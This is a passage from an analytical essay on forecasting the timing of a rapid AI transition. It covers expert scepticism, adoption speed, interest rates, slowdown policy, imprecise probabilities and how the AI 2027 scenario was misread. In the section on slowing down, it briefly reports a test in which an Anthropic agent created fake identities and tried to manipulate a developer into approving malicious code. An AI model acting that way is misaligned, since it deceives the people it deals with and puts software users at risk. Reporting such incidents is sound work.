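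The Forum essay defines AGI strictly, as a system that matches people in reliability, originality, ability to adapt to new problems and ability to learn from few examples. It reports that about three quarters of AI experts doubt that scaling up language models will lead to AGI. It concludes that AGI needs a new paradigm, and that seven years would be too short to develop one even if somebody found it soon.

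A commenter replied that in 2018 language models were little more than a paper or two. Seven years later, companies had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on them, and they were passing exams that no AI of 2018 could have attempted. The writer answered that after those seven years they still weren't AGI. For the three years to the end of 2029, the writer's argument is stronger, because a paradigm that nobody has found yet would have to overtake human experts in less than half the time that language models have already had.

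The main question is whether AI needs a new paradigm. Suppose the chance of a rapid transition by the end of 2029 is 15% if improved language models are enough and 0.5% if they aren't. Someone who is 75% sure that they aren't enough should put the total chance at about 4%. To put it below 1%, they would need to be almost 97% sure.

The past year has made that confidence harder to defend. The Forum essay expressed doubt that AI agents would improve rapidly, but their success rate on OpenAI's longer research tasks has more than doubled since March 2026. The essay also noted that language models had not made a novel scientific discovery. AI has since disproved a famous conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, by connecting two areas of mathematics that nobody knew were related.

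Neither result shows that AI learns from as few examples as people do. But AI might outperform experts without learning that way. The program AlphaZero became better at chess than any human by playing far more games against itself than a person could play in a lifetime. So even if AGI is decades away under a strict definition, that does not rule out a rapid transition sooner.

The essay's estimate should also allow for the chance that its argument is wrong. If the argument is 95% likely to be sound, and the chance of a rapid transition by the end of 2029 is 15% if it isn't, the overall chance is about 0.85%, more than eight times the essay's figure. Near-certainty that a transition will happen by then is even harder to justify, because anyone who gives LeCun and Marcus even a 5% chance of being right can't be 99% sure of it.

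### Work without an answer key

AI has improved fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer, because a model can practise those on its own. Narayanan (2026) uses this pattern in *What will be left for us to work on?* to predict what self-improving AI would achieve in the near term. He thinks speed and efficiency could improve greatly because they are easy to measure, but researchers don't yet have a clear test for creativity.

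Narayanan suggests one reason creativity may be hard for today's systems. People seem to think with compact concepts, built from a few basic elements, and they revise those concepts while they work on a problem. This may be why sleeping on a problem helps. Current models can't revise their concepts this way, and most research on continual learning tries instead to stop models from forgetting. He calls these ideas hypotheses that still need testing.

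His team has begun to test AI on open-ended research. It gives agents a few thousand dollars and a question that researchers have already answered in a paper but not yet published, so the agents can't find the answer online and the paper's authors can judge the results. In the first two cases, the agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both results. Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance*, an index of their essays, lists the finding under the title "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research". Two cases are a small sample, however, and Laplace's rule would still give a 25% chance of success on the third attempt.

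An interviewee named Yang raises a similar objection in Der Spiegel (2026). Today's models can't take a goal such as developing a superintelligence and break it down into smaller tasks by themselves. They are also bad at evaluating their own results, so developers who let AI write most of their code still check it line by line.

Weak judgement would hardly delay the automation of coding, but it would delay AI that outperforms experts at nearly all cognitive work, because so much expert work depends on judgement. The evidence since 2025 is mixed. Models still did badly on METR's two tests of judgement, though some newer models are better at designing evaluations than the best models of a year ago. Someone who is 80% sure that this weakness will last beyond 2029, and who uses the 15% fallback if it doesn't, would put the chance of such AI by then at about 3%. Getting below 1% takes about 94%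 confidence that the weakness will last, which a handful of tests can't justify.

### Experience that takes calendar time

Even a superintelligent system might not be able to do senior jobs at first. In his July 2026 interview, Ord compared such a system to an exceptionally bright graduate, who could be the best applicant in journalism, finance or politics, but only for entry-level jobs. The head of a large company relies on relationships, knowledge of its culture and experience of earlier crises. Ord guessed that the system could take between six months and 20 years to reach a senior level, depending on the job.

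Many copies of an AI could pool what they learn, and simulations might replace some experience. But adding copies doesn't let an AI learn from a recession that hasn't happened yet. Organisations also leave much of what they know unwritten, and may not want to share the rest with an AI company.

If the delays for different jobs are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between Ord's two limits, a superintelligent system that appeared in mid-2028 would reach senior level in about 30% of jobs by the end of 2029, but would not do so in 95% of jobs until early 2045. Taken literally, this implies that the probability of AI outperforming senior experts at *nearly all* cognitive work by 2029 is well below 1%.

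Relying on that result would be a mistake, because it depends on the word "nearly". AI that outperformed senior experts in 30% of jobs, and every junior employee in the rest, would already be a drastic change. AI research probably also has one of the shorter delays, because laboratories keep detailed records and can repeat many experiments quickly. Nobody can test Ord's range until such a system exists, and a system much cleverer than any graduate might need less experience than he supposes.

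### Adoption at human speed

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) give the most developed case for a slow transition. They call AI "normal" because they expect it to change society only as fast as people find uses for it and reorganise their work around it. A normal technology can still have major effects, and they count electricity and the internet as examples.

"AI as Normal Technology", by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, distinguishes four stages: the invention of new methods, the development of products, early adoption, and the adaptation of whole organisations and laws. Each stage has its own speed limit, and the last is the slowest. Narayanan thinks this last stage takes decades and has not really started even in software engineering, where people adopted AI early.

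People who expect a slow transition cite electricity as their main precedent. Factory owners gained little when they first replaced their steam engines with electric power. Large productivity gains came only about 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, once owners had rearranged their factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

Safety concerns slow adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most still rely on decades-old statistical methods. Hospitals had good reason to be careful with a sepsis prediction tool that did well in tests by its maker, Epic, but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One sign it had learned to use was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which can't give that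 doctor an early warning.

The number of people who use AI can also be a misleading measure of how much they use it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

Narayanan's keynote adds two more obstacles. He estimates that coding was only about a third of software engineers' work to begin with, and that AI isn't shrinking the rest, such as finding out what customers need and taking responsibility for the product. If AI cut the coding to nothing, the same engineers could produce at most one and a half times as much. The second obstacle is reliability. His team found that it had risen by only five or ten percentage points in about two years, while accuracy had risen sharply. If an agent with 70% accuracy always succeeds on the same 70% of tasks, a company can safely hand those over, but if it fails unpredictably on any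 task 30% of the time, someone has to check everything.

Evidence since 2025 partly supports them. The Mayo Clinic uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, yet Prospect reports that it employs far more radiologists than it did in 2016, when Hinton predicted their obsolescence. Newport argues in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* that the promised year of the AI agent never came. The economist Tyler Cowen expects human bottlenecks to limit AI to raising economic growth only from about 2% to 2.5% a year, according to *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026). But AI companies' revenue has grown faster than forecasters expected, so customers are paying for AI quickly, whether or not they have reorganised around it.

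AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that advanced AI would spread slowly. An electric motor couldn't redesign the factory, but AI that outperformed experts could do much of the redesigning, which weakens the comparison with electricity. Narayanan answers that many of the limits are outside computing. Clinical trials, for example, often need thousands of patients and 10 to 15 years.

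All this delays the transformation of the economy, not the arrival of very capable AI. Narayanan and Kapoor write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that they expect slow effects "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly". Narayanan has since gone further. In the abstract of his May 2026 talk at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *Adapting to the Transformation of Knowledge Work*, he calls the automation of most cognitive labour a possibility worth taking seriously. In an interview that Kling quotes in *AI Links, 7/18/2026* (2026), he predicts that AI will do any task that people can specify precisely. He expects humans to keep the work that nobody can specify, because leaving it to AI would involve "unknown unknowns".

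*Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?* reasonably objects that this future seems to include AI to which chief executives could hand most of their big decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor also describe only what they see as the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it, so their work can't be cited as support for a chance below 1% that AI will outperform experts by the end of 2029.

### What interest rates can show

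People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer in the future or to die soon, so borrowers have to offer them higher interest rates. *AGI and the EMH* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) therefore argues that real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, should be high if transformative AI is near, whether it turns out well or badly. But real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. The paper concludes that either investors were right to think transformative AI unlikely for decades, or they were making an enormous mistake.

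A simplified example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a bond pays out in T years, and its payment will be worth practically nothing to the buyer if AI has by then made everyone vastly richer or killed them. If the chance of this is p, the bond loses a share p of its value, and its yearly real interest rate rises by

−ln(1 − p) / T

A 15% chance within three years would raise the interest rate by 5.4 percentage points, while a 1% chance would raise it by only about a third of a point. Low rates are evidence against a 15% chance, but they can't distinguish 1% from 0.1% because many other things move rates by a third of a point. For example, *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (Horwich, 2026) describes how the boom in data-centre construction pushes rates up while weaker housing investment offsets the effect.

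Interest rates in 2026 still showed no sign of an imminent transformation. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Bond Market Sees AI Boom Differently from Warsh*, the US central bank's main rate in May was 3.50–3.75%, slightly below inflation. But the central bank sets that rate, and an energy shock had raised inflation. Investors have more influence over the rate for a five-year loan that starts in five years, which was about two percentage points above inflation. Even if the chance of a transformation accounted for that whole gap, the chance would be about 2% a year in the early 2030s, by the reasoning in the example. Ord's median of 2038 implies almost 6% a year, assuming a constant hazard rate.

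In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded in March, Basil Halperin discussed why interest rates did not yet reflect Silicon Valley's growth expectations. Economists are still arguing about the reasons. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) report that Federal Reserve policymakers have debated how AI affects rates, and cite a new paper in which Chow and his coauthors defend their original argument.

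In reply to the argument from low interest rates, a commenter on Chow and colleagues' essay doubted that traders have any probability of transformative AI in mind. If they don't, we can't infer from low rates what they would conclude if they studied the question. *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?*, from the investment firm PIMCO, suggests that AI could push real rates down for some years because people save more when the future looks uncertain. That would hide the upward pressure on rates even if investors did expect faster growth.

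Another reply is that adoption may be slow. If AI outperformed experts in 2029 but took decades to spread, it would make few people rich in the meantime, and there would be little reason for interest rates to rise beforehand. Market prices are therefore evidence mainly about economic transformation. Someone who starts with a 15% chance of transformation by the end of 2029, and thinks low rates are three times as likely if it isn't coming, should lower that chance to about 6%. To get below 1%, they would have to think low rates are more than 17 times as likely if it isn't coming. That would require a lot of trust in traders who may never have considered the question.

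### Slowing down on purpose

A deliberate slowdown could, if long enough, delay every milestone, including a jump in capability inside a laboratory. If AI would otherwise outperform experts in mid-2028, development would have to stop for 18 months to push that date past the end of 2029. By comparison, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August 2026.

Ord favours a moratorium on superintelligence until society finds a compelling case for lifting it, and believes that the United States and China could eventually agree not to build it. He argues that the two sides could verify such a deal, which many people assume is impossible. His example is from the Cold War, when the two superpowers agreed to cut up bombers and leave the halves on the runway, where the other side's aircraft could see them. Countries might destroy equal numbers of AI chips in a similar way.

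But an agreement of this kind takes years. Ord's main reason for optimism is that gradual progress would make the danger visible to political leaders, whereas a rapid transition would give them the least time to react. A moratorium could also backfire if companies kept accumulating chips during it and raced ahead once it ended.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that in one test an Anthropic agent created fake identities and tried to manipulate a real software developer into approving malicious code. Incidents like this add to the pressure for controls. The same article describes companies and investors organising around self-improving AI. OpenAI hired Lilian Weng, a co-founder of a rival company, to lead its work in this area, and the start-up Recursive Superintelligence has raised hundreds of millions of dollars.

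If the chance of a rapid transition by the end of 2029 is 15% without a slowdown, a slowdown that prevents half of the cases would leave 7.5%. It would have to prevent more than 93% of them to bring the chance below 1%. Few people would expect a policy that no government has adopted to be that effective, so the possibility of a slowdown can justify a considerably lower forecast but can't rule out a rapid transition.

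### From the laboratory to the economy

A sceptic can combine arguments. Two independent arguments that are each 80% likely to hold would bring the 15% below 1%, but the arguments from missing abilities and from work without an answer key are probably not independent, because a method that let AI learn from a few examples, as people do, would greatly weaken both. If the second argument fails in half of the cases in which the first does, both fail 10% of the time and the 15% falls to about 1.6%. A well-informed sceptic can therefore put the chance of AI outperforming experts at nearly all cognitive work as low as one or two per cent, but needs unusually high confidence to go much lower.

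It is easier to justify a chance below 1% for a full transformation of the economy by the end of 2029. AI would first have to become capable enough, and companies, courts and hospitals would then have to reorganise in the time left. If the first step has a 15% chance, the second must have a chance below about 7% to keep the combined chance below 1%. The history of electricity, the small share of working hours that AI had reached by 2024 and the length of clinical trials all support a figure that low. Someone who gives the first step a 50% chance could also stay below 1%, but only by giving the second a chance below 2%.

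The case is weakest against a jump in capability inside a laboratory. Slow adoption doesn't prevent one, since a company can use its own AI in its research without waiting for customers or regulators. Tacit knowledge is also a smaller obstacle there, and computers can check the results of much of the work. METR judges that the pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled. Narayanan thinks recursive self-improvement is achievable in the laboratory, though he denies that it would automatically lead to superintelligence or immediately put people out of work. He and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote to their 2025 guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself.

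## One probability, a range of probabilities, or neither?

A well-informed sceptic can put the chance of a rapid transition by the end of 2029 at 1% or 2%, while other forecasters put it at 20% or more. Someone who has weighed both sides may still feel unable to choose a single figure and prefer to give a range or no probability at all.

### Two kinds of range

The forecast "There is an 80% chance that it arrives between 2028 and 2060" gives a range of dates. It comes from a single distribution over arrival dates, which also gives an exact probability for any year. The forecast "The chance that it arrives by the end of 2029 is between 2% and 25%" gives a range of probabilities for one event. That range requires more than one distribution, because each distribution gives only one probability of arrival by the end of 2029.

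People confuse a wide range of dates with a range of probabilities because both sound like ways of admitting ignorance. Ord gives a wide range of dates but precise probabilities. His 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years, yet in Forethought he gives a single figure, one in five, for the chance that the milestone arrives in the first five years. Someone else could be sure that it will arrive between 2028 and 2032 but have no idea how likely each year is.

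Forecasters who give a range of probabilities should also make clear whose uncertainty it describes. Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance of AI that dominates top experts before 2028. This could mean that some of them would say 35% and others 65%, or that each of them finds every figure in that range acceptable. If they hold different precise figures, the outcome will support some of those figures more than others.

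### The case for a single number

A precise probability can be scored once the outcome is known. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If there is no rapid transition by the end of 2029, a forecast of 1% scores 0.0001 and a forecast of 20% scores 0.04. If there is one, they score 0.98 and 0.64. A range of 2% to 25% has no single score, and a forecaster can avoid ever being wrong by giving a range of 0% to 100%.

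A precise probability also determines which bets someone should accept. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if the transition happens. Someone who gives it a 10% probability should buy the ticket for less than $10 and sell it for more. Someone with a range of 2% to 25% would buy below $2, sell above $25, and refuse both at any price in between. Many decisions don't allow refusing both. A ministry either pays for a precaution or doesn't, and each choice makes sense only for some probabilities.

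People who decline to give a number often imply one anyway. Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, points out that critics of assigning probabilities to AI risk still call it "negligible". Such words are hard to interpret. When the intelligence analyst Richards Heuer asked 23 NATO officers what probability they attached to such phrases, their answers differed widely.

Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, compares verbal and numerical forecasts made before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. In mid-December the magazine *Foreign Policy* wrote that Moscow "probably won't" move, and in late January President Biden called an invasion a "distinct possibility". Metaculus forecasters gave 34% in mid-December, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, 13 days before the invasion. A reader could see from the numbers how fast opinion was changing.

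Numerical estimates also let us check whether someone's beliefs are consistent, which we couldn't do if they only called a risk "negligible". One of Hickman's own examples fails this check. She imagines someone who puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million, but would raise it to one in a thousand if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day, an event they give a 1% chance. A 1% chance of reaching one in a thousand already implies an overall risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times the original estimate. Similarly, if a sceptic puts a rapid transition at 0.5% but would move to 20% if METR found a doubled pace at a second company, then to be consistent they can give that finding at most a 2.5% chance.

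### When nothing favours 40 over 50

Suppose a forecaster has to choose a median waiting time and has reasons for both 40 and 50 years, but no way to weigh them against each other. Choosing 45 would add precision that the evidence doesn't support. With imprecise probability, the forecaster can instead keep every distribution with a median between 40 and 50 years and report what the whole set implies.

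Imprecision means that the forecaster can't say exactly where the distribution should be centred or what shape it should have. This differs from having a wide distribution. A single distribution with a median of 45 years can spread over centuries and still give one exact probability for 2029.

Whether the median is 40 or 50 years makes little difference to the probability of a transition in the next three years, which is 5.1% or 4.1% with a constant hazard rate. The shape of the distribution matters far more. If the set also includes lognormal distributions whose 80% intervals run from a third of the median to three times the median, the probabilities range from 0.05% to 5.1%. Someone who holds this set can't rule out a rapid transition, because some of the probabilities exceed 1%, but also can't say that the probability is at least 1%, because others are lower.

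Forecasters often face choices like this. In April 2026, AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo now thought AI would need a time horizon of one year at 80% success, rather than three, before it could automate coding, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With his doubling time of four months, that change alone brings his forecast date for automated coding forward by about six months. In August, Lifland and colleagues noted that disagreement about how far the horizon trend will accelerate can also produce "vastly different predictions".

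Forecasters have done reasonably well on events with few precedents, so their intuitions about AI may deserve some trust. Those intuitions may be good enough for coarse comparisons. A forecaster can have sound reasons to think that a median of 2060 is too late without having any reason to prefer 2033 to 2031. But success on other questions doesn't show how precise an intuition about AGI can be, because those forecasters learned from frequent feedback on elections, wars and markets, and nobody has had feedback on the arrival of AGI.

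### How much can a set learn?

When new evidence arrives, the forecaster applies Bayes' rule to every distribution in the set. Suppose the range is 2% to 25% and, under every distribution, the evidence is five times as likely if a rapid transition is coming as if one isn't. The range becomes about 9% to 63%. Both ends have risen, but the gap between them has grown from 23 percentage points to 53. Much more evidence of the same kind would narrow the range again, with both ends near 100%.

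If a set of probability distributions is very wide, evidence may not narrow the range of estimates at all. In Davidson's method, the number of virtual successes controls how slowly failures lower the estimate. Suppose a cautious forecaster uses one virtual success but allows any first-trial probability between 0 and 1. After 70 years without AGI, the range for the next year has shrunk from 0–100% to 0–1.4%. If an even more cautious forecaster also allows any number of virtual successes, the range stays at 0–100%, and would stay there after seven thousand more failures. One distribution in this set has a first-trial probability of 50% and a million virtual successes, so it still gives practically 50% after 70 failures. Others stay just as close to 1% or 99%.

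To learn anything, the forecaster has to leave some distributions out, and the evidence doesn't determine exactly which ones. If nothing favours 40 over 50, it is fair to ask what favours a lower limit of 2% over one of 1.5%. Defenders of precise probabilities add that anyone who can judge which distributions are too extreme should also be able to give the less credible ones less weight. Averaging with those weights turns the set into a single probability.

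The best reply is that coarse judgements are easier than fine ones. It is easy to reject a distribution that ignores seventy years of failure, but harder to decide whether 6% deserves more weight than 9%. That justifies using a range, provided the forecaster admits that its ends are rough. But using a range doesn't make it easier to rule out a rapid transition. A sceptic who averages the distributions into a single probability needs only that average to be below 1%, while one who uses a set needs every distribution in it to give a probability below 1%. Someone who claims to be nearly certain that a rapid transition will happen likewise needs even the lowest probability in the set to exceed 99%.

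### Are such probabilities too unreliable for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, want governments to disregard estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They think a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. The first is a reference class, such as the past accidents among similar drivers that an insurer uses, but nothing in the past resembles extinction by AI. The second is a theory, such as the physics that astronomers combine with records of small asteroid impacts to estimate the risk from large ones, but no comparable theory exists for AI. The third is personal judgement, and they call the resulting estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers".

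Forecasters' estimates vary. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the middle half of AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%, while three quarters of superforecasters put it at 1% or less.

A good track record wouldn't settle who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, and the other does too, except that he never goes below 1%. It would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the more accurate forecaster would get the better Brier score. Under the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, it would still take about 100 million.

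They also suspect that scoring rules raise estimates of small risks. Someone who finds 0.1%, 1% and 10% equally plausible gets the best expected score by reporting the average, 3.7%, rather than the middle estimate, 1%.

How much of this applies to timing depends on the part of the argument:

- *Reference classes* exist for the date of AGI, but they are weak. Davidson's classes of past technologies left a range of 0.3% to 1.7% for three years, counting calendar years alone.
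- *Theory* is hardly better for timing than for extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor object to forecasts that assume AGI will need about as much computation as a human brain, and economists' models of self-improving AI can't yet settle whether progress would accelerate or slow down.
- *Track records* are more useful for timing, because AI reaches or misses milestones every year. Todd could score 18 months of forecasts, and at the end of 2029 people will be able to check forecasts of a rapid transition by then.

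The need for a trillion forecasts also arises only with tiny probabilities. Suppose one forecaster gives 5% to each of 20 milestones, another gives 40%, and one forecaster's probabilities are correct. If the outcomes are independent, that forecaster gets the better Brier score at least about 95% of the time. The real test is weaker, because AI milestones are far from independent and benchmarks are an imperfect guide to the transition itself, but events can still in principle distinguish 5% from 40%. No feasible record could distinguish 1% from 0.01%, so anyone who puts a rapid transition at 0.01% can't defend that figure by pointing to past scores.

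Narayanan and Kapoor call forecasts of AI milestones "more achievable and meaningful" than forecasts of extinction. Their main complaint about milestone forecasts is ambiguity, and it applies fully to forecasts of timing. More than 1,300 Metaculus forecasters had given an average 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure, but only because the question's criteria required just good results in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

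Their standard also depends on what a government wants to do. They object to limiting people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. For less restrictive measures, such as preparing for economic disruption, they accept forecasts that wouldn't persuade everyone. An uncertain estimate for 2029 could therefore justify a contingency plan but not a ban.

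None of this makes the probability low. A reader commented under the essay that uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument, and that the essay still confidently states that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary. Its authors also use numbers at times. When Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of disaster at only 15%, they replied that this was about a thousand times too high to count as optimism, which implies a limit of roughly 0.015%.

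### Evidence for, evidence against and ignorance

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Andrew Lohn (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology would use more than one number to describe uncertainty. He distinguishes randomness, such as how a die will fall, from ignorance of what is on its sides. He thinks ignorance dominates in AI risk and that a single probability hides it. Risk analysts have several alternatives, including fuzzy sets and probability boxes, and Lohn concentrates on Dempster–Shafer theory.

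His example is a die of which one has seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. The *Belief* that a star will come up is the evidence for it, 1/6. The *Plausibility* is whatever the evidence against it leaves open, 4/6, because only the two blank sides are certain not to be stars. Someone asked for a probability might say 1/3, the share of stars among the sides seen so far. Lohn writes such a state of knowledge as a triplet,

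[C, N, I]

where C is the evidence for the event, N the evidence against it and I the ignorance. They add up to 1. Belief is C, Plausibility is C + I, and the probability is C / (C + N).

An analyst can also allow for an unreliable source. If a witness who is 80% reliable accuses someone, Lohn counts the accusation as 80% evidence of guilt and assigns the other 20% to ignorance, because an unreliable accusation is not evidence of innocence.

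Now take one forecaster who gives a rapid transition by the end of 2029 a 20% chance and another who gives it 1%, and suppose an analyst considers each of them 50% reliable. Halving their figures and assigning the rest to ignorance gives

[0.10, 0.40, 0.50] and [0.005, 0.495, 0.50]

To combine them, the analyst multiplies every part of one triplet by every part of the other. The evidence for the transition comes from the cases where both point to it, or where one does and the other is ignorant:

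0.10 × 0.005 + 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.005 = 0.053

The cases where the forecasters contradict each other come to

0.10 × 0.495 + 0.40 × 0.005 = 0.0515

Lohn describes two ways to handle this conflict. Yager's rule adds it to ignorance. Dempster's rule discards it and scales up the rest by dividing by 1 − 0.0515. Both rules assume that the forecasters have independent evidence. For forecasters who interpret the same evidence differently, he suggests logarithmic pooling, which takes the geometric mean of each part of the triplets and rescales the results to sum to 1.

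| | Belief | Plausibility | Probability, C / (C + N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of 20%, half trusted | 10% | 60% | 20% |
| Forecast of 1%, half trusted | 0.5% | 50.5% | 1% |
| Combined by Dempster's rule | 5.6% | 32% | 7.6% |
| Combined by Yager's rule | 5.3% | 35% | 7.6% |
| Combined by logarithmic pooling | 2.3% | 54% | 4.8% |

The last probability corresponds to the geometric mean of the forecasters' odds, because logarithmic pooling does the same calculation with ignorance added. Belief and Plausibility show how little the analyst relies on either forecaster, which a reader couldn't tell from the 4.8% alone.

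The method can also help show where two people disagree. Suppose one person's triplet is [0.005, 0.495, 0.5], which gives a probability of 1%, and the other's is [0.005, 0.02, 0.975], which gives 20%. Their Belief is the same, so they agree about the evidence *for* a rapid transition. They disagree about the evidence against it, so they should discuss the sceptics' arguments rather than METR's report. Lohn therefore wants policymakers who ask for a probability to also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

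High Plausibility is easy to misread because it can come from ignorance alone. If the analyst trusted nobody, a rapid transition would have a Plausibility of 100%, and so would the absence of one. Lohn expects that "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" may motivate more aggressive policy, but a number that rises as the analyst knows less is a poor reason to act by itself. Requiring a low Plausibility would also make it nearly impossible to rule anything out. If a sceptic gave the transition a 0.1% chance, the analyst would have to consider that sceptic more than 99% reliable to bring the transition's Plausibility below 1%.

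A more serious problem is that the combination rules treat a 50% chance as the neutral starting point. In the earlier example, two people's independent evidence raised each of their probabilities from 4% to 20%, and together justified 60%. Combining two [0.2, 0.8, 0] triplets with Dempster's rule gives only about 6%, because the rule treats 20% as evidence *against* the transition. An analyst who uses the rule therefore has to ask forecasters about their evidence instead of converting their published probabilities into triplets.

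Lohn concedes that the rules can disagree and sometimes give paradoxical results. He also notes that analysts have less practice with Belief and Plausibility than with probabilities, which could make their judgements less accurate. His two questions don't depend on any of the rules, and they may be the most useful part of his proposal.

### How *AI 2027* became a prediction

Careful forecasts can lose their uncertainty when other people repeat them. Ord thinks almost everyone who hears "four years" takes it to mean roughly three to five years, even if the forecaster meant a median with decades of uncertainty on one side. He adds that most people treat a named year as the moment when they may start complaining that nothing has happened, though forecasters might hope they will treat it as a median.

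A mode is easier to misread than a median, because the chance that an event happens by its most likely year can be below 50%. A scenario is the easiest to misread, because it describes a single path in detail. If a scenario has ten steps and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole scenario has only about an 11% chance.

*AI 2027* built its scenario around a mode, the single most likely year, and put that year in its title. Kokotajlo's median was already later than 2027 by then, but Astral Codex Ten admitted that the year would be "annoying to change". According to Ord, many media outlets then reported 2027 as a sharp prediction. In November 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) added a note to *AI 2027* "to prevent misunderstandings", explaining that they didn't know exactly when AGI would be built and that their medians had been somewhat later than 2027.

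The note didn't prevent alarming headlines. In September 2026, the Argentine news outlet Perfil published *Cómo sería el día en el que la IA nos mate* ("What the day AI kills us would be like"). Only the body of the article explains that the scenario doesn't claim this will happen, and that 2027 was just its authors' most likely year for AGI.

Journalists are only partly to blame. The scenario's introduction calls it a "best guess" and adds, "Our goal is predictive accuracy." Lifland and Kokotajlo later graded what they called its "concrete, falsifiable predictions". A forecaster can make a best guess about the order of events while expecting them to happen later than the scenario's dates, but few readers will distinguish the two claims unless someone points out the difference.

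Lifland and colleagues' November 2026 title, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", also leaves out the "likely" in their forecast and the condition that nobody deliberately slows AI development. Mother Jones quoted a similar sentence from Kokotajlo alongside other alarming statements, but reported that even most people in AI safety think the extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months.

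### What to tell a minister

Ord imagines a policymaker who has finally understood Kokotajlo's distribution and sums it up as having no idea when AI will arrive, since it could be next year or six presidential terms from now. He considers this a much better summary than "four years", though it leaves out some of what the distribution contains. A minister would also need a rough idea of how likely the early dates are. A briefing based on Ord's own forecast might read:

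Nobody knows when AI will be able to transform society. It could happen before 2030, but it will probably take longer, and it may take many decades. In March 2026, one researcher estimated about a one in seven chance that it happens before 2030, a one in two chance that it happens by 2038, and a one in ten chance that it takes more than a century. Other well-informed people would put the chance of it happening before 2030 several times higher or lower.

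The one in seven lies between Ord's 10% for the first three years and 20% for the first five. The wording gives three dates so that none looks like a deadline, and it states the range of dates separately from the disagreement about probabilities. If a minister asks how seriously to take one in seven, one possible answer is that it is slightly less likely than rolling a six. This comparison may help because people react so differently to percentages. Khan considered 15% reassuring, but it bewildered many experts.

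A briefing also has to state what the forecast assumes governments will do. Another commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gives the example of an asteroid heading for Earth. If everyone expects a mission to deflect it, the chance of an impact may be close to zero, but that is no reason to cancel the mission. Similarly, a forecast for 2029 that already allows for a government slowdown would mislead a minister into thinking the slowdown is unnecessary. The minister needs to know the probability without a slowdown and how much a slowdown would change it.

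## How should one decide when an early transition cannot be ruled out?

A minister who has been told that nobody knows when a rapid AI transition might happen still has to decide what to do about it. One option is to do nothing, and people often choose it because they mistake uncertainty about the timing for safety.

### From "we can't know" to "it will be fine"

The safe uncertainty fallacy is the argument that because we have no idea how a situation will turn out, it will turn out fine. Scott Alexander named it in 2023, in the Astral Codex Ten post *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. Not knowing the outcome is no reason to expect a good one. Alexander wrote that people had reasoned this way about AI timelines for years, and he pointed out that when you have no idea when something will happen, the answer sometimes turns out to be "soon".

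He was replying to Tyler Cowen, who was writing about the risk of human extinction rather than when AI might transform the world. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, Cowen (2023) argued that nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would bring, and that nobody can foresee the effects of AI either. He recommended "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario is fairly unlikely. He expected great upheavals in which the good would considerably outweigh the bad, and he had funded work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend.

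Alexander looked for a stronger version of the argument and tested three candidates on an imaginary case in which astronomers see an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching the Earth. The first candidate starts from a low base rate, because hardly anything has ever threatened to kill everyone. But the base rate depends on which cases we count. Humanity has survived about a hundred major inventions since the start of farming, while in about a dozen cases, by Alexander's count, a more intelligent human species wiped out the one before it. The second candidate gives extinction a 1% chance because it is only one of a hundred possible outcomes, but anyone could lower that chance further by adding harmless outcomes to the list. The third assigns zero probability to anything that nobody has proved. Alexander compared this to doctors who said early in the COVID-19 pandemic that there was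 no evidence of the virus spreading between people, when nobody had yet studied the question.

Alexander went too far the other way when he wrote that total uncertainty about a statement calls for a probability of 50%. Ignorance alone doesn't justify a low probability or a high one. If we apply his rule separately to arrival in 2027, 2028 and 2029, the probabilities add up to 150%, which is impossible because the transition can arrive in only one of those years.

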